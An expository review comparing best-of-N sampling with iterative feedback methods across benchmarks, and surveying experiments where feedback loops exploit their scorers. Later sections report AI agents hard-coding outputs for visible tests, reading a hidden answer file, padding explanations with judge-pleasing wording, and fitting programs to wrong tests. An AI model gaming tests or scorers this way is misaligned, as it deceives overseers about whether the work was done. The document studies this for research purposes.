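Best-of-N differs from IAD only in that it sends the original prompt every time, so comparing the two methods at the same N tests the effect of the material IAD adds to the prompt. IAD is slower because it has to finish each answer before starting the next.

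Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the answer IAD keeps at each step never moves further from the ideal answer, assuming that the verifier ranks every pair of answers as an ideal model would. Best-of-N would also be safe from over-optimisation with such a verifier, so the proof does not show that IAD is safe with a flawed one.

### Web pages from rough sketches

The most detailed results are for Sketch2Code, a benchmark in which a model writes the code for a web page from a hand-drawn sketch. The benchmark uses three scores to measure how closely the model's page matches a finished reference page for that sketch.

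The layout score measures how well the buttons, pictures and blocks of text overlap with those on the reference page. It divides the area that two matching blocks share by the total area they cover. If a text box is the right size but half its width too far to the right, the two boxes share half a box and together cover one and a half, so the overlap is 33%. The text score measures how well the text matches the reference, and the image score compares how the two pages look. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the three scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with human satisfaction.

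The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash at temperature 0.6, with the layout score as the verifier. They also included Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer without an outside scorer.

| Method | N | Layout (used for selection) | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
| Self-Refine | 2 | 19.5 | 19.4 | 10.7 |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 11.7 |
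| Self-Refine | 6 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 11.6 |
| Best-of-N | 2 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Best-of-N | 4 | 24.0 | 22.6 | 15.9 |
| Best-of-N | 6 | 25.8 | 22.9 | 17.7 |
| IAD | 2 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 15.3 |
| IAD | 4 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| IAD | 6 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 19.1 |

IAD led on every score at every N. The text and image scores, which Chakraborty and colleagues included as a check for over-optimisation, rose too.

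IAD's lead over best-of-N on layout, the score best-of-N was selecting by, shrank steadily from 3.3 points at N = 2 to 1.0 at N = 6. Its lead on the other scores fell and then rose again. At N = 2, 4 and 6, it was 2.9, 1.5 and 2.0 points on text, and 1.8, 1.1 and 1.4 on images. Between N = 4 and N = 6, best-of-N gained 1.7 points on layout but only 0.3 on text. This could be an early sign that better layout scores were no longer bringing better text, or it could be chance, since the differences are small and the table has no margins of error. The image score rose by 1.8 points over the same range, which is evidence against a general loss of quality.

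The best-of-N layout scores are close to what we'd expect if the scores of the model's pages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 6 points. On that assumption, best-of-N would need about 5 pages to match IAD's score with 2 pages, 6 or 7 to match its score with 4, and about 8 to match its score with 6. IAD's first revision therefore improved the score about as much as three to four extra draws would have, and each later revision about as much as one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that comparing methods at chosen budgets doesn't show whether continuing a session still beats starting afresh. Here, after the first revision, a user might do about as well by drawing fresh pages in parallel.

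The large gain from the first revision also casts doubt on the idea that IAD works because it contrasts the best and worst answers. At N = 2 the model has written only one earlier page, which is both the best and the worst, so IAD's lead at that point must come from showing the model a single previous attempt with an instruction to improve it.

The prompt included only the first 200 to 300 tokens of that attempt, although pages usually ran to more than 2,000. Chakraborty and colleagues found that showing whole pages could make the model's next output less varied. A web page's code often begins with the rules that control its layout, which may be why such a short excerpt was useful.

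Self-Refine's layout score stayed near 20, well below best-of-N. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the model struggles to judge its own work on this task because a rough sketch looks so different from a finished page. Some of its criticism was also vague. After five rounds, its feedback was that the page closely resembled the sketch but "still needs significant layout adjustments".

Another version of IAD used the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge, with instructions to focus on layout and visual match. The judge compared each attempt with the reference page and wrote short advice for the next. With six attempts, this raised the layout score from 26.8 to 28.0, but the text and image scores stayed within about 0.1 points of those for ordinary IAD.

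### What happens without randomness

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether IAD's gains came from feedback or from random sampling. They lowered the temperature to 0.1, 0.05 and 0, so that the model would write nearly the same page every time it received the same prompt. At temperature 0.1, best-of-N stopped improving after two pages, at a layout score of about 21.9, while IAD still reached about 26.

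Best-of-N plateaued because the generator's outputs lacked variety, not because of over-optimisation. The proxy reward itself stopped rising, since each new page was almost a copy of one the system had already scored, and a perfect scorer would have reached the same plateau.

The four-point gap also exaggerates the practical advantage of feedback. Best-of-N scored 25.8 with six pages when the temperature was raised to 0.6. A user would choose a suitable temperature for each method, and feedback would then lead by about one point at N = 6.

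The test also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the scores. Adding an earlier page to the prompt changes the next page even at temperature 0, and keeping the best of several different pages might be enough to reach 26. A stronger test would swap the labels on the best and worst pages, or show the model earlier pages chosen at random. IAD's lead at N = 2 and temperature 0.6 is better evidence for feedback, because best-of-N also had plenty of variety at that temperature.

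### Database queries and online shopping

In Text2SQL, the model translates a question in English into a database query. Chakraborty and colleagues used BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions about 95 large databases. A query counts as correct if it returns the same results as the reference query. In this version of IAD, a Gemini model receives the result of running each query, scores the query and suggests corrections.

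IAD was more accurate than best-of-N for the same number of model calls, including calls to the judge. But in this test, best-of-N ran all its queries and chose one that gave the most common result, without using a judge. IAD's lead therefore combines the effect of feedback with the effect of having a judge.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, IAD answered 68.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for E-SQL, the best earlier system in the comparison. But E-SQL used GPT-4o, and IAD scored 66.0% with that model. IAD led by only 0.4 points when both systems used GPT-4o, so most of the 2.5-point difference probably came from the base model.

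WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent searches for products, clicks through pages and tries to buy something that fits a customer's request. A purchase succeeds if it meets every requirement, including price and options, while the progress score gives partial credit. Best-of-N made three attempts and took a majority vote, while IAD had three rounds of feedback.

| Base model and method | Success | Progress |
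|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, single attempt | 29.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best-of-N | 30.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, IAD | 38.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o, single attempt | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o, best-of-N | 41.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o, IAD | 44.7% | 74.6% |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, IAD raised success by 9 points, but average progress fell by 2.5 points. Turning a poor purchase into a perfect one can't lower progress on that request, so IAD must have done worse on other requests, by enough to outweigh the improvement. If a perfect purchase counts as 100% progress, average progress on failed purchases fell from about 63% to 53%. Part of that fall occurs because some near misses became successes and left the group, but this can't explain the fall in the overall average.

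The result is still good for a customer who will return anything that isn't exactly right, but less clearly good for one who would settle for a close match. With GPT-4o both measures rose, so the method doesn't necessarily cause the trade-off.

Some of the WebShop gain from feedback may come from correctly formatted actions rather than better shopping. One of the feedback prompts reminded the model how to format its actions, and a weaker Gemini model needed several rounds to get the format right. Clearer instructions at the start might have given best-of-N part of the same improvement. Best-of-N also gained little because its attempts were so similar, and raising the temperature further made the model add irrelevant details to its searches.

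### How far the IAD results carry over

The Sketch2Code verifier compares each attempt with the finished reference page, which someone who needs the model to turn a sketch into a page wouldn't have. The experiment therefore shows what IAD can do with an unusually well-informed scorer, but not how it would perform with a scorer available in ordinary use.

The layout score was both the verifier and the main result, and the text and image scores depend on the same reference page. Chakraborty and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with the text score as the verifier, and then with the image score. IAD beat best-of-N both times. Human ratings of the selected pages would be a more independent check.

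The IAD paper tested the method with a poorer verifier by adding Gaussian noise to the scores at N = 2. IAD stayed ahead under mild noise, but its lead shrank as the noise grew. This is a useful check on reliability but a weak test for over-optimisation, because independent Gaussian errors shouldn't make true reward fall as N grows, and extreme errors are unlikely to appear with only two pages. A scorer that consistently overrated one style of page would be a harder test.

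IAD's lead over best-of-N also narrows with stronger models. When generating a single page, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 23 on layout, compared with about 18 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and best-of-N came closer to IAD with the newer model. All of these models are old by late 2026 standards, so developers shouldn't expect the same gains from IAD with a current one.

### Why later attempts repeat earlier ones

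Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They used models that reason at length before answering, namely Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a maths competition, and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

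In the sequential method, the model saw either its last answer or all its earlier answers and tried again, giving up to eight answers. In the parallel method, it wrote the same number of answers independently. The final maths answer was then chosen by majority vote, and the final program was the one that passed the most tests. The parallel method did better on both kinds of task. Gu and colleagues tested three possible reasons for this.

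The parallel method might have won because it chose among all its answers, while the sequential method returned only the last. Giving both the same selection step narrowed the gap on programming, because some sequential chains had replaced a correct program with a wrong one. But even with a perfect checker picking the answer, the parallel method stayed ahead, so its answers included a correct one more often.

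Long prompts might also have confused the models. To test this, Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each programming problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one answer per problem, its accuracy barely changed, from 62.2% without the extra code to 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it.

The remaining explanation, that the model explores less after seeing its earlier answers, had the most support. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, independent programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.88, while sequential ones averaged 0.96. The models also reasoned much less once they could see earlier answers, in some cases averaging under 2,000 tokens. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, though it kept receiving the same error message.

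This fits with Chakraborty and colleagues' decision to show only a short excerpt of each web page. It also helps explain why IAD's later rounds improved results no more than ordinary draws did.

Gu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of answers, but not the same amount of computation. Later sequential answers involved less reasoning and so used fewer tokens, which made the parallel method's lead smaller per token than per answer. But the shorter reasoning was part of why the sequential method did worse, and asking the models to criticise their earlier work didn't fix the problem. On the maths problems, the instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than a request to find the problems in the previous answer and improve it.

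### When revision undoes good work

A model that revises an answer can break something that was right. Suppose a share *p* of its first answers are right, revision fixes a share *r* of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share *d* of the right ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

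Revision therefore helps only if *p* is below $r/(r+d)$. If it fixes 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the break-even point is 67%. A model that is right half the time gains 2.5 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time loses 3.5. This is one reason revision may help strong models less than weak ones. IAD limits the damage by keeping the incumbent, but only if its verifier correctly identifies worse revisions.

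Yang and colleagues tested cheap reasoning models on 350 tasks and counted every model call in the total cost, including calls for criticism and selection. The table shows how many tasks DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed. Revision and parallel attempts could each use up to four times as many tokens as a single attempt.

| Task | Total | Single attempt | Criticism and revision | Parallel attempts, model chooses |
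|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 60 | 46 | 48 | 52 |
| Programming | 100 | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Work in phone-style apps | 160 | 78 | 55 | 81 |
| Command-line tasks | 30 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

For the app and command-line tasks, the parallel system compared several plans but carried out only one, because its actions changed the environment and it couldn't start again. The revision system paused every two steps so that the model could review its own work, without feedback from a separate scorer. On the app tasks, these reviews gained 11 successes and lost 34.

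On maths, revision cost about 10 cents a problem, compared with 18 for the parallel method. Its gain was smaller than it looks, because one of the two extra successes came from replacing an empty answer rather than correcting the mathematics.

Repeated sampling can also do badly when the selection method is poor. Yang and colleagues had five models each write three candidate programs for 100 problems, then choose one. The models submitted 376 correct programs out of 500. In many of the failures the model returned no usable choice, and submitting the first non-empty program in those cases raised the total to 437. Using each problem's example tests to choose raised it to 453, out of the 457 cases with at least one correct candidate. A researcher who tried only the first method would have concluded that parallel sampling hurts programming, when the selection step was at fault.

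### Runs that continue past their best result

Feedback can guide a model over hours of work rather than over a few answers. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve a separate language model by designing its training data. An agent proposes a data set, a fixed system trains and tests the model, and the agent uses the results to plan its next attempt. Each attempt starts from the same untrained base version of the model. Four agents each worked on six benchmarks, for 24 runs in total.

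A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. In 23 runs the agent continued after reaching its best score, and its last attempt scored below that peak in 18 of them and matched it in 5. These counts show that the latest attempt is a poor choice to submit, but they aren't enough to show that feedback failed, because no run could end above its own best score.

A later attempt beat the first in 58% of runs, which is less than chance would predict. If the attempts were unrelated and equally good on average, the first of four would be the best a quarter of the time. The median run had 4.5 valid attempts, so a later attempt should beat the first in roughly three-quarters of runs without any learning. With only 24 runs and some tied scores, this doesn't prove that feedback was useless, but it gives no sign that later attempts were generally better.

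One exception was an agent that scored below 15% for eight attempts on a set of competition maths problems and then jumped to 55%. Stopping early would have missed that result. On Terminal-Bench, however, the agents spent between $24 and $97 after their peaks without improving.

Keeping the best version protects a run from later declines, much as keeping the incumbent does in IAD. In all 12 runs that Meng and colleagues examined for this, the submitted version had the highest score seen so far. But those scores were noisy. One model's score fell from 64% during the search to 52% in the final test, while another's rose from 15.7% to 20.2%. The final test used the same tasks in fresh environments, so it didn't measure performance on new tasks.

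Comparisons also need a baseline score from before the training being tested. In a separate run, an agent built on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve a model of the same family at software repair. The model had scored 33% before any of this training. Its scores rose from 8% to 22% over several attempts, which would look like steady learning without that baseline.

### Feedback from running the answer

Feedback did better when it gave the model information it couldn't have produced by rereading its own work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this most directly, because it compares the same methods with and without test results. A *harness* is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model. Some recent systems revise it automatically after each round of attempts, and the paper tests whether this beats trying again.

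The experiments used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and gave each method five attempts at each task. The table shows averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, a task counts as solved if at least one attempt passes the tests, because the system can then return that attempt.

| Method | Solved without test results | Solved with test results |
|---|---|---|
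| Single attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential revision | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |

Without test results, having the model choose among its own independent attempts beat sequential revision by 3 points. When each new attempt could use the previous attempt's test result, sequential revision scored about 5 points higher than independent attempts and led with all three models. Both methods used the tests to select the final attempt in this second comparison, so better selection can't explain the difference. Revision solved some tasks that five independent attempts didn't.

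However, the same tests guided the revisions and determined the final result, so an agent could in principle learn to pass them without doing the task properly. Ruling that out would require a separate set of tests.

The revised harnesses didn't help on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let the system revise its harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after revision. The apparent improvement on the original tasks came mostly from adaptation to those particular tasks, plus the benefit of several attempts.

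Gu and colleagues found a similar dependence on test results. When the model saw error messages only from the example tests, sequential attempts still did worse than parallel ones, partly because the feedback stopped once a program passed those tests, even if it was still wrong. When the messages also covered the hidden tests used for grading, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model did about as well sequentially as in parallel, but a 7-billion-parameter model still did worse sequentially. Few programmers have access to such a complete set of tests.

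Feedback from execution also seems valuable when there is no single right answer and some solutions are better than others. *HeuriGym* (2025) has models write programs for nine practical problems, such as assigning airline crews to flights. The system runs each program on five small examples and reports errors, broken rules and costs, and the model then revises the program. The final score comes from a separate set of larger cases.

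That score combines quality, which compares the cost of the model's solutions with an expert's, and yield, the share of cases with a valid solution. It is the harmonic mean of the two, so a program with 80% quality and 50% yield scores 0.62. On a delivery-routing problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as follows:

| Examples in the feedback | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.333 |
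| 5 | 10 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.283 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.235 |

Ten rounds without examples scored no better than one round with five examples. More turns alone didn't help, and the gain depended on what the model could learn from running its program. However, the experiment covered only one problem and one model, at temperature 0, and it doesn't show how ten varied, independent programs would have scored.

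The share of cases with a valid solution also rises with more rounds. For o4-mini, it went from 53.2% after one round to 69.7% after five and 74.8% after ten. But *HeuriGym* counts a case as solved if any round up to that point solved it, so the figure can't fall and would rise with repeated sampling too.

Another comparison comes closer to separating the two. Three evolutionary search systems each generated hundreds of programs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't feed execution errors and rule violations back to the model. They scored about 0.45 across the benchmark, while the ordinary loop with ten rounds scored 0.62. *HeuriGym* attributes the gap partly to the missing feedback and partly to the way the systems kept patching the same flawed starting program.

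Revising the harness produced the largest gains in long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its memory, skills and tools raised its average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compared successive frames to find what had changed.

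On five longer strategy and simulation games, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. In all of these games, the baseline was an agent that also received feedback but kept a fixed harness. The results show that storing lessons and building tools can make feedback more useful, but without a group of independent attempts, they can't show whether feedback beats repeated sampling.

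### Combining the two

Independent attempts are good at producing variety, but *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the model has solved the problems it finds easy, each further problem often takes exponentially more computing. Feedback can raise the quality of each attempt, but it makes the attempts more alike. A system can get some of both benefits by running several separate feedback loops and keeping the best result.

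Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested a version of this with teams of agents working together. They used a 27-billion-parameter model, a budget of 100 agents and 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips. A verifier could score every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers compared the two.

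Their explanation is that independent agents produce many results with a low average, while one large team produces a single result and so gains nothing from selection. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 is 1.5 above it. If results from teams and single agents vary equally, the best result from ten teams of ten will on average beat the best from 100 single agents once working together raises the average result by about one standard deviation.

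## Experiments in which feedback loops exploit the scorer

In the opening example of the mathematical analysis, 0.1% of the model's answers are wrong but get the highest score. With 24 independent draws, the user gets one of these answers 2% of the time. Feedback can change those odds, because each new prompt shows the model what scored well. If the overrated answers score well because of their formatting, the model may format its next attempt more heavily. If that raises the chance of an overrated answer to 1% per draw, the user gets one 21% of the time.

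Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely. A feedback loop can exceed that limit because one example in the prompt can make a rare kind of answer common. The danger is greatest when a partial version of an exploit gets partial credit, because the loop can then approach the full exploit in small steps. If only the complete exploit raises the score, the scores can't be used to guide the search, and the loop has to find the exploit by luck, as independent draws would.

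Many loops keep the highest-scoring attempt so far, which guarantees only that the proxy reward of the kept attempt never falls. If a scoring error inflated that attempt's score, a better answer with a lower score can't replace it, and the loop puts the overrated attempt into the next prompt as the example to improve on.

### Early evidence from essays and tweets

*In-context reward hacking* is when a model comes to exploit its scorer through the text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays. One copy of a model graded each essay against a rubric and suggested changes, another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people graded each version against the same rubric, without seeing the other versions.

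With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In one published example, the first rewrite mostly rephrased the story, yet the judge raised its mark for detail from 5 to 8. The judge later gave the same text a 9 and then a 7.

A copy of GPT-3.5 that graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds gave marks close to the human ones, so the conversation's history seems to have caused the inflation. The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same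 way, but they didn't test this directly. GPT-4 also inflated its marks, though less, and the human marks for its essays rose in the later rounds.

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, published the same year by Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, looked at feedback from the environment. A model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic. A more accurate measure of engagement wouldn't have helped, because the score left out toxicity.

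### Program search against automatic scores

Newer evidence comes from systems that search for better computer programs. A scorer runs each program, the system keeps the best ones, and a language model edits them to produce new candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison with best-of-N. It analyses 600 runs of three search systems on five tasks, with 200 programs per run, and compares them with 8,000 independently written programs per task. The model was GPT-5 mini. The paper also checks whether the winning programs performed their tasks.

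| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with only 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that misreports its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Running a language-model server | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
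| Two geometry problems | No faulty programs, because the scorer checks the output | 0 of 120 each |

On transaction scheduling, the best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent program for the same number of tokens. Once the researchers excluded schedules that left out transactions, the ratio fell to 1.02.

This doesn't prove that feedback makes exploits easier to find. Three runs found the faulty schedule, about one discovery per 8,000 programs. At that rate, a set of 8,000 independent programs would have a 37% chance of not containing it.

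The difference from best-of-N is clearer after the exploit has been discovered. In the worst run, over a third of all candidates scored at the exploit's level, and the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. Someone who spots a faulty winner in best-of-N can usually check the runner-up. In these three runs, the exploit had filled the top of the list, so Oved and colleagues had to exclude the runs from the comparison.

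The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, every winning schedule included all the transactions, though the reported price was wrong in three winning data-transfer plans.

One remedy is to check candidates before the search builds on them. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent read each program's code and stops suspected exploits from becoming the starting point for later programs. This may limit the spread of an exploit that the scorer accepts, provided the agent recognises it.

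Exploits often break a rule that the scorer doesn't enforce. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searched for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The search produced a program that discarded nothing. The scorer didn't check how much memory a program kept, so it accepted this one.

Google DeepMind's program-search system, AlphaEvolve, has also exploited its scorers. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user said it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. An AI critic reviewed each scoring set-up for known weaknesses before the search began and caught many common ones, but exploits still often appeared.

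In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), AlphaEvolve designed small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The classifiers improved less on the final tests than on the scores used during the search, and the researchers also found reward hacking. Some of that shortfall may be due to the winner's curse.

### Coding agents that work towards visible tests

A search that keeps the best-scoring attempt can discard a better one. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents build large programs while running a set of visible tests, and hidden tests then check whether the same features work together. In one search, the coding agent Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a program that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests. The search chose this second program, which passed 97%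 of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A gap like this can mean that the program is unfinished rather than that the loop has exploited the tests.

Agents also exploit flaws in data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut and a public score to improve. One task resembles predicting customers' spending when the same customers appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can look up each customer's past average, which scores well but fails on new customers.

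Two judging models classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. An explicit warning against such methods lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In most of the runs that both judges counted as exploits, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its own method, so the agents often had the information they needed to avoid it. But the experiment had no independent-sampling group, and an agent might notice the shortcut in the data before it sees any score, so the result doesn't show how much of the exploitation comes from feedback.

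Wrong test results can lead a model to break a correct program. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and revised its program. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over the rounds.

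The models rarely cheated openly. The most common error for most of them was to conclude that they had misunderstood the problem and solve a different one. GPT-5 often changed its program to fit a wrong test, then reversed the change when a correct test appeared.

The same two wrong tests would probably do little harm in best-of-N, because nearly every independently sampled program would fail both and the ranking would hardly change. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but the comparison shows how an error can be harmful as feedback without harming selection.

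They did find that training the generator can help. Ordinary training on revision had increased a small Qwen3 model's identified errors of this kind from 229 to 855. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training cut them to 85. After eight rounds of revision with wrong tests, the model trained on those examples had an accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 41.4% for the model trained without them. Its accuracy was slightly lower on a separate set of problems with correct tests, perhaps because it had become less likely to accept feedback.

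### Exploits stored in a prompt or memory

A loop can revise a system's instructions instead of a single answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly on legal documents. An optimiser model rewrites the prompt of an agent that reviews contracts, and the system keeps the new prompt if the agent's score doesn't fall.

In one case, a judging model compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser told the agent to begin every explanation with stock wording full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

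The exact size of the jump is uncertain. No set of fewer than 65 cases can produce both percentages, and the test sets Wahi scored this way had at most 19 cases each. The figures therefore either come from different sets of cases or combine several test sets. They also come from single runs with one family of models. The unchanged precision is still good evidence that the better score didn't reflect better reviewing.

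In another case, a data error labelled one contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the scorer counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the agent worse at reviewing later contracts.

An exploit in a shared prompt, unlike one in a single essay, affects every answer written with that prompt. Testing the prompt on new documents may not reveal the exploit, because the wording can raise the judge's scores there too. On Wahi's largest test set, one round of prompt revision raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases available to the optimiser and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are evidence against memorisation of particular cases, but a language model judged both groups, so both gains could still reflect an exploit.

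People can read a stored prompt and restore an earlier version, which is easier than finding an exploit in a model's weights. However, it may be hard to predict from the text how a new instruction will affect behaviour.

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi points out that a prompt can make an exploit common, and best-of-N can then amplify it. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of overrated answers in the opening example from 0.1% to 1%, while 80% of answers are still wrong with low scores. The best N falls from 24 to 15, and peak accuracy falls from 97% to 82%. A developer who keeps N = 24 gets 78%, so N needs retuning after the prompt changes. The usual bound on best-of-N's KL divergence still holds, but only relative to the model with the new prompt.

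An agent's memory can preserve an exploit in the same way. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a full memory of earlier games, and put the answers in a hidden file. Models often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always read it again in later games.

Part of this pattern would appear even without memory, because the runs with one exploit come disproportionately from models prone to exploiting. Repeating the test with the memory wiped between games would show how much memory adds. With memory, the model at least doesn't have to find the file again.

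### When a loop is more exposed than best-of-N

More informative feedback helps a model fix real faults but can also reveal how to satisfy the scorer. A bare score shows only which attempt did better, but a model can copy a test's expected output. Written objections can have a similar effect. In Wahi's system, a reviewing model can reject a proposed prompt, and the optimiser gets up to three attempts with the earlier objections in view. Wahi acknowledges that a prompt accepted on the third attempt may be better or may just suit the reviewer.

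Making the visible tests more demanding doesn't reliably solve this. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden results fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest giving the generator and the judge different histories, though the evidence comes from one old model. Using a different model as the judge may not be enough if it has the same weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows this in a related setting, where training changes the generator's weights. A small Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K maths problems. Its pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The training also affected other models' verdicts on the new answers. When the researchers rewarded correct final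 answers instead, the judge's pass rate wasn't inflated and accuracy rose by about three points.

The same experiment with a Llama model produced a smaller effect. Before training, the Llama judge accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3. A judge that already accepts many wrong answers gives the generator more mistakes to exploit.

More rounds give a loop more chances to find an exploit and build on it. In *SpecBench*, the typical gap between visible and hidden results never disappeared as the search went on, and the worst gaps grew in several settings. With 24 attempts in total, six separate loops of four rounds should be less exposed to this problem than one loop of 24, because an exploit can spread only within the loop that finds it. However, the final choice among the six loops could still select a result that uses the exploit.

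A feedback loop can be less prone to over-optimisation than best-of-N if its critiques are accurate. Suppose accurate critiques raise the share of right answers in the opening example from 19.9% to 59.9%, while overrated answers stay at 0.1%. The best number of attempts is then 7, and the selected answer is right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for 24 independent draws. The loop is safer because it needs fewer attempts, which gives it fewer chances to produce an overrated answer.

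This benefit depends on correct feedback. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving over the rounds when all the tests were correct, but kept getting worse when two were wrong.

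## Experiments that renew the scorer

A feedback loop with a fixed scorer can exploit the same error round after round. Developers can instead correct the scorer between rounds. They select answers with it, ask people to judge some of them, retrain the scorer on the new judgments, and select again.

For the email summariser, annotators might compare a week's winning summaries with ordinary ones. If the reward model has been overrating summaries with invented details, the annotators will see many of them among the winners.

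### Why fresh labels help

In the opening example of the mathematical analysis, people who label 1,000 random answers will find about one overrated answer, too few for a reward model to learn from, but they will find about 630 if they label 1,000 winners of best-of-1,000. Labelling the winners therefore covers the kind of answer that was rare in the old scorer's training data.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. They therefore trained the best language model they could, had crowd workers compare its answers, and retrained the reward model on those comparisons. Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting language models to ones trained on a fixed data set.

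In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that scoring errors among the best answers cause most of the harm when a model is heavily optimised. The formula for *V(N)* gives a similar result for best-of-N when N is large. Suppose true reward is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a scorer ranks the best tenth of answers correctly but reverses the order of the rest. Best-of-50 then averages a true reward of 0.976, compared with 0.980 for a perfect scorer. Best-of-10 averages only 0.65, compared with 0.91, because a third of the time none of the ten draws is in the top tenth.

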